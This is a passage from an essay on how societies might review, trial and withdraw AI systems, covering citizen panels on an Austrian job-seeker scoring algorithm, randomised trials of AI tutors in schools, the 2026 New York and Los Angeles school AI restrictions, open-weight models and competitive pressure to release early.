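Even people who agree on what matters may not understand the system they are reviewing. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 43 people in Austria who had no technical knowledge of AI. The study used a real system that Austria's public employment agency had commissioned to predict each job-seeker's chance of finding work. Counsellors would have used the prediction to decide what help to offer, and could have overruled it only by giving a reason. Privacy objections halted the project in 2021, before the agency had put it into use.

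Twelve participants worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups. The researchers gave them a mock newspaper article and access to 36 short explanations printed on paper. Participants then answered four questions about an invented job-seeker called Harald, such as whether he could appeal. The groups also had ten minutes to decide whether the agency should use the system, and could attach conditions.

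In the scores that Schmude and colleagues list, people working alone answered about 3.2 of the four questions correctly on average, compared with 2.2 for group members. Several people working alone worked out Harald's exact score, while every group made an educated guess. The comparison is not quite fair to the groups, though, because eleven of the twelve people working alone had been to university, against roughly half of the group members, and they had 20 minutes for the questions, while the groups had 15.

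The groups also varied widely. One group of job trainers and their colleagues, who knew and trusted one another, got everything right. The two groups made up mainly of job-seekers averaged 1.5. One woman said she was "too stupid for that", and another participant felt the others had already said everything. The people with the most at stake thus contributed least, which suggests a serious risk that a panel will not protect the people a system affects.

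The Austrian researchers protected dissent better than an Amish council meeting does in one respect. Participants recorded their verdicts on coloured slips and dropped them into a container, so nobody else could see how they had voted. A secret ballot lets a discouraged person vote honestly, but the group still doesn't hear what that person knows. Schmude and colleagues suggest combining time alone with time in a group. Job-seekers might also do better if they first met with a counsellor they trusted and if other job-seekers had helped to write the explanations. One participant compared the existing explanations to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the context.

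Participants noticed things that a technical test could easily miss. In one example, the system gave a woman with a degree who was looking for IT work a 30 percent chance of getting a job, and a man with only compulsory schooling who was looking for cleaning work a 52 percent chance. A group of employment staff found this strange and saw that she had lost points for the district she lived in. People can ask whether an agency should treat job seekers that way without understanding the statistics. Across the study, participants most often asked for explanations of the system's context, including why the agency wanted it and who was responsible. Lay people are probably poor judges of whether a model can write a computer virus, but they seem much better suited to the questions of a second review.

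### Thirty days and three months

The hardest part is reconciling slow panels with fast releases. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A European Citizens' Panel on the health of democracy, which dealt with technology among other subjects, finished in November 2026. AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports that around 150 people took three months over it. The June order allows thirty days, which would have run out two months before the panel finished. An Amish district may wait six months just for its next council meeting.

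One proposed shortcut is to have AI programs deliberate for people. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where a program interviews each user and then joins discussions on the user's behalf. By late May, the site had hosted 140 discussions among 159 such programs. The programs' opinions tended to sound alike, and in one discussion 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Opinions the programs wrote on their own had an average similarity score of 0.745 (higher means more alike), compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The shortcut is also a strange way to review an AI system, because AI models would answer for people who are trying to decide how far to rely on AI models.

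It would be better for a panel to meet twice a year and set conditions for kinds of use than to judge every model. This would follow Dixie Dillon Lane's advice to start with a general rule. Suppose the panel decided in April that any chatbot sold to schools must let teachers see what pupils ask it. When a new model arrived in August, technical reviewers would only have to check whether it met this condition, which they could easily do in thirty days.

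The panel would still have to decide whether the company could release a function before the next meeting if the rules don't cover it, such as a voice that young children take for a real person. If the company could, millions of children might be using it by October. If it had to wait, the delay could last six months, about twice the longest in Amodei's plan, but the company could still sell the rest of the model.

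## Adopting AI in stages and being able to withdraw it

A panel can require companies to let teachers see what pupils ask a chatbot, but each school still has to find out whether its pupils learn anything from using one. The University of Maryland had built an AI study assistant that answers questions from a course's own slides, documents and recordings, and planned to offer it to all 40,000 students. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, first asked for a study of whether students learned from it.

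In autumn 2025, researchers picked 15 of 30 instructors at random to add the assistant to their courses. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant, roughly the difference between the middle of a class and the 36th percentile. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university was still holding off on a wider release in October 2026.

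This was staged adoption, because the second step depended on the first. It was also easy to stop, since most of the 40,000 students had never had the assistant.

### Turning Ivan's bargain into a procedure

Ivan's bargain with his bishop has no written list of fears and no date for a decision. An institution trying out AI could add both. Before the trial, it would choose willing users, write down the effects it fears, set a review date, and decide what to measure and who can stop the trial. It would keep the old method usable during the trial.

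Suppose a school district has 24 seventh-grade maths teachers, each with one class, who would all like to use an AI tutor. The district picks 12 of them by lot to start in September. The other 12 teach as before and get the tutor in February only if the January results are good enough. If the keenest teachers went first, nobody could tell whether the tutor or the teachers had made the difference. Even with the lottery, the results would apply only to willing teachers, so reluctant ones should come later, with a trial of their own. The pupils haven't volunteered, so their parents need a way to refuse.

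Before September, the district writes down what would count as failure. The figures here are invented.

| Feared effect | Measure | Result that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils learn less | A paper test in January, without AI | Tutor classes score at least 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Weaker pupils fall further behind | The same test, for last year's lowest quarter | They score at least 0.3 lower than similar pupils in the other classes |
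| Pupils stop asking one another for help | Observers count requests in two lessons a month | A third fewer requests than in the other classes |
| Teachers can no longer manage without the tutor | One week without it every half-term | More than two teachers can't run a normal lesson |

Pupils should take the test without AI because an AI tutor can improve their homework without teaching them anything. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to a chatbot solved more practice problems but did worse in an exam without it. A version of the chatbot that only guided students avoided this harm.

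The district also has to allow for chance. Suppose each class has 25 pupils, and differences between classes account for a tenth of the variation in scores. The measured gap between two groups of 12 classes then has a standard error (its typical error due to chance) of √(2 × (0.1 + 0.9/25) / 12), or about 0.15 standard deviations. Under the first rule in the table, the district would stop the tutor about 87 percent of the time if it really lowered scores by 0.37, and about 9 percent of the time if it had no effect. The district would need about 870 classes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.07. A local trial can therefore detect a serious harm, but the district has to rely on larger studies elsewhere to detect small benefits.

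Keeping the old way working means that teachers still give some lessons without the tutor and the school keeps its textbooks. Los Angeles launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, and it later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). A school that had reorganised its teaching around such a platform would have had to rebuild its lessons mid-year.

The official who bought the tutor is a poor choice to decide whether to stop it, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. The district could leave that decision to a small panel of teachers and parents, and let any teacher stop using the tutor in their own class. Permission to use the tutor would end on 31 January unless the panel renewed it, so the trial would end, rather than continue unnoticed, if the panel failed to meet. The contract has to end then too, and a company will probably charge more per month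 for a five-month contract than for a three-year one.

### Why the trials of AI tutors disagree

Researchers have already run several trials, but the results conflict, so they may not replace a trial of the district's own. The last column of the table estimates where a student from the middle of the class would end up.

| Trial | How students used AI | Comparison | Effect, in standard deviations | Percentile |
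|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1,763 pupils, eight weeks | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 on a maths test | 60th |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools, two years | Optional help during maths practice | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in maths | 52nd or 53rd |
| University of Maryland, 2,379 students, one term | Optional study assistant | Other sections of the same course | −0.37 in final grades | 36th |
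| 19 universities, 7,200 students, three terms | Tools designed by each instructor | Classes that started a term later | +0.32 in exams | 63rd |

In Sierra Leone, teachers made sure that pupils used the AI. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes lessons in which the teacher set the goals, pairs of pupils worked through the material with Google's Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Classes averaged about 15 hours of use, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for. Pupils were mainly trying to get an answer in only 5 percent of conversations. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests.

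In Tennessee, pupils in daily remedial sessions could open Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the practice website Khan Academy, with one click. Nearly all of them tried it, but Oreopoulos and Low found that the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and used it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, with no detectable change in how much pupils wrote to it. Pupils have also made little use of other tutors. LA School Report describes a program that pupils were supposed to use for an hour a week but used for about two minutes in one district and five in another.

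In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* (Khan), Khan Academy's founder prefers a higher Tennessee figure, 0.14, an estimate for a full year of active participation. Neither figure shows what the AI added. The gains were about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy practice without a tutor, so a district would want to compare the same program with and without its AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes such a comparison for another program in the same county, with more than 6,000 pupils. Those with AI help attempted fewer questions, so a district that judged the tutor by completed exercises would not have measured what they learned from each one.

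The results of the first two trials may differ less than they seem to. In Sierra Leone, the effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting score, which implies that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. Pupils in the Tennessee trial, who were behind in maths, gained about the same. This could be a coincidence, since the two trials differed in almost everything else, but a district buying a tutor for its weakest pupils should not expect the headline result from Sierra Leone.

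The Maryland result is harder to believe. Only about 15 percent of students with access to the assistant used it. Across all courses, not just matched sections, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations. If the assistant harmed only its users, they would have had to lose almost two standard deviations on average (0.29 / 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 3 percent of the class. The education researcher Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that one could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason.

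The assistant may have affected students who never opened it, for example if their instructors answered fewer questions or posted less material. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held for non-users too. But instructors also set the grades, and with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could account for much of the gap. The trial is weak evidence that the assistant does harm, but it also found no sign of a benefit, so the provost still had a good reason to wait.

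The trial at 19 universities had the opposite result. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, invited instructors to design AI tools for their own classes and gave them technical help. Instructors built coaches that answer a question with another question, simulated companies for students to interview, and exercises for exam practice. Students then sat exams without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to letting instructors decide. Maryland's instructors also had choices, including a mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two had it switched on at the end of the term. Building a tool may matter more than having the freedom to build one. The trial at 19 universities was too small to show which designs worked.

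The same AI tutor can produce different results in two districts, depending on what teachers do with it, what it replaces and whether pupils use it. That is the main reason to run a local trial, and small trials are practical. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), teachers ran randomised trials of a science tutor for pupils preparing for GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16. Pupils with the tutor scored about a third of a standard deviation higher. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the second, and more dropped out from the group without the tutor than from the group with it, which could have biased the result.

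Unless a lottery decides who gets a tool, comparing people who use it more with people who use it less is a poor guide to its effect. Barshay describes a maths tutor that 6,000 pupils in Arizona could use. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week went on to score 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less, but this may be because they were already keener on maths.

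The tutor can also change during the trial. Google updated Gemini six weeks into the Sierra Leone study, and pupils continued with the new version. An update that only makes explanations clearer does little harm, but if it adds a voice that acts like a friend, the panel should treat it as a new technology, as some Amish churches did when phones gained web access.

### New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted AI first and left gathering most of the evidence for later. On 2 September 2026, eight days before the start of school, New York City announced that it would pause pupils' use of generative AI through eighth grade for one year. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) puts the number affected at nearly 600,000, about two-thirds of all pupils. High schools can join a pilot of five vetted tools, limited to 50,000 students, or about one in six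 high school students. The city bans companion chatbots in every grade.

The city's first guidelines, issued in March, restricted nothing. Parents organised and brought about a pause, which most of the City Council had endorsed before the mayor and the schools chancellor announced it.

Los Angeles acted a day earlier and with less discussion. *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026), published on 1 September, described how residents could help a district committee reconsider the use of AI. That same day, officials announced that software was already blocking all generative AI on pupils' laptops and tablets. The news surprised both parents and the school board, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026).

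Both restrictions cover the 2026–27 school year. In the meantime, Los Angeles officials are writing new guidelines (Sunil, 2026, *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*), and in New York a commission will report back. Each city therefore has a natural time to reconsider, but a review also needs evidence. Hidalgo's summary of the New York announcement lists no result that would lengthen or end the pause. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) adds that city officials admit they have little hard data on how much AI their schools were using, so they will struggle to say what the pause changed.

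Both districts have banned ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it by May, and that Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August. The new restrictions could end the same way if nobody collects evidence while they last.

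New York could use its high school pilot for this. If more schools apply than it has room for, it could choose among them by lot and give the same tests at every school that applied. It has also separated a technology's functions, as some Amish churches do. Chalkbeat reports that officials are switching off the AI features in 38 programs, so schools could keep using the programs without them.

Neither city controls what children do at home. *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (Ross, 2026) points out that pupils can still open a chatbot on their own devices. This affects trials as well as bans, because pupils in a class without the school's AI tutor may still use other AI. A trial therefore compares the tutor with whatever pupils already use.

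### Copies and dependence

A school can stop paying for an AI tutor that runs on a company's computers, and in 2026 the federal government's export controls took two Anthropic models away from the public for weeks. Neither method would withdraw a model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, were already public, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines. The developer can delete the original file, and a government can punish firms that keep using the model, but they can't find every copy.

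A developer that wants to be able to change or withdraw a model should therefore publish its weights last, after testers and then the public have used the model on the company's own computers. People who depend on the model may want the weights sooner, because having their own copy makes it more reliable. A district with its own copy can keep exactly the version it tested, and no company can change or withdraw it.

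Withdrawal can also fail when users are able to stop but have too much to lose. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) gives Airbnb and DoorDash as examples. The chairs consider the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years.

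The chairs want to restrict these models, so they have a reason to stress how hard removal would be. A firm that only sends a model questions and reads the answers could probably switch quickly. One that has trained the model further on its own records and built other software around it would have to redo much of that work. The chairs are mostly asking firms to replace one model with another, since they also recommend building up American open models. Going back to working without AI would be harder still if the people who knew how to do the work had left.

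The Holmes County families who sold their horses had the same problem. Going a week without the tutor every half-term is an easy way for the district to notice it early. A hospital or bank that did the same might discover in the second year that only two people still knew how to do the job by hand.

### When rivals don't wait

A trial takes time, and a competitor can use that time to get ahead. Suppose two AI companies can each wait for a trial to finish or release a model immediately. If both wait, each gains 6. If both release immediately, each gains 3, because both must deal with harms that a trial would have caught. If only one waits, it gains 1 and its rival gains 8. Each company therefore gains 2 more by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, even though both would gain more if both waited than if both released immediately.

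A law or an agreement can change this if it imposes a penalty of more than 2 on a company that jumps ahead. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that jump ahead, the penalty has to be more than 4. A company loses little by breaking a voluntary promise, like the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, unless customers or officials punish it.

Competitors have made binding agreements before, even across borders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty, which made refusing to join expensive. It also gave poorer countries more time to comply. But manufacturers could sell substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a country that delays a powerful AI model has no equivalent substitute. It would also be hard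 to check whether a rival was secretly training one. An agreement on AI therefore needs better inspection than the ozone treaty did, and a short delay is easier to agree on than a permanent limit.

*The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that competition makes the Amish approach hard to copy. It claims that an Amish shopkeeper can close on Sundays because no other shop is open. This exaggerates how isolated the Amish are, since their builders and furniture makers compete with outsiders. The essay suggests starting with households and small organisations, and with rules that work without anyone else's cooperation, such as turning off the internet at ten at night.

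Competition is a much weaker objection to trials in schools. If Los Angeles waits a year to adopt an AI tutor, it loses nothing to New York, and each can learn from the other. Pupils do compete, since someone who writes every essay alone may get lower marks than classmates who use a chatbot. A rule for the whole class removes that disadvantage.

### People who never agreed

Like the e-bikes of Holmes County, AI can affect people who had no say in allowing it. An employer may use it to sort applications from people who never use a chatbot, and a criminal may use a model to plan an attack on a hospital that never bought that model.

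Trials often miss such effects because researchers look only at users. A district that gave the tutor to half the pupils in each class could measure whether those pupils learned more than their classmates, but not whether the teacher paid less attention to everyone. If it instead assigned the tutor to whole classes at random, it could compare pupils who refused the tutor with pupils in classes that never had it. If the Maryland losses among non-users are real, they are this kind of harm, and letting students opt out would not have protected those students.

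People who bear such effects should have a say in whether the trial continues, so the district's panel should include parents who refused the tutor. This works when the effects stay inside a school, but not for a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, because even a small trial can put distant strangers at risk. Someone has to examine such a model before it is released, even for a trial among willing users.

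### Going first

Unlike the Amish, the first country to use a powerful AI system cannot watch others use it first, which is why a year of watching was worth nothing in the earlier calculation.

One reply is to let some places start before others. A state could divide its school districts into three groups and give AI tutors to one group a year, in an order drawn by lot, with each step depending on the results so far. The second group could then see how the tutors worked in the first before starting. Because the first group takes a risk that benefits the others, all districts would prefer to go last. To offset this, the state could pay for the first group's tutors and for extra teachers in case the tutors fail.

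Like Ivan's trial, this would miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses AI, such as employers no longer trusting written applications. Other effects take longer to appear than the gap between groups. A child who starts with an AI tutor at seven will be looking for a job more than ten years later, and no school system will wait that long. Places that are supposed to wait can also start early, and effects in the first group can spread to the rest.

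New York and Los Angeles have accidentally created a rough version of this, because districts elsewhere still use AI. Researchers could compare how maths scores change in both groups of districts by summer 2027. But the cities chose their own policies and differ from other places in many ways, so a lottery would give a much clearer answer.

### Kelly's doubt

All of this assumes that people will give up a technology when the results are bad. Kelly doubts they will. In The Technium he writes that modern societies are "good at trying first; not good at relinquishing", except as individuals. He thinks people would have to give things up together and support one another to follow the Amish, and he had seen no evidence of this.

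The school bans of 2022 and 2023 fit Kelly's view, since both districts were reconsidering them within months. The ozone treaty and San Diego's decision to end its licence-plate cameras are evidence against it, at least if a government's decision to give something up is enough. He seems to require more than that, and few San Diego residents had to change their habits.

A closer match is Wait Until 8th, a pledge by American parents not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade. It takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. The parents are delaying phones, which is easier than taking them away, but they rely on one another much as members of a church district do.

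So Kelly is probably too pessimistic about technologies that an institution buys on people's behalf, and closer to right about those that people own and enjoy. AI tutors mostly belong to the first kind, because a school board can cancel one and few students will object. A chatbot that a teenager talks to every night at home is more like the phones that Amish members hide, and it will still be available after a school cancels its own tutor.
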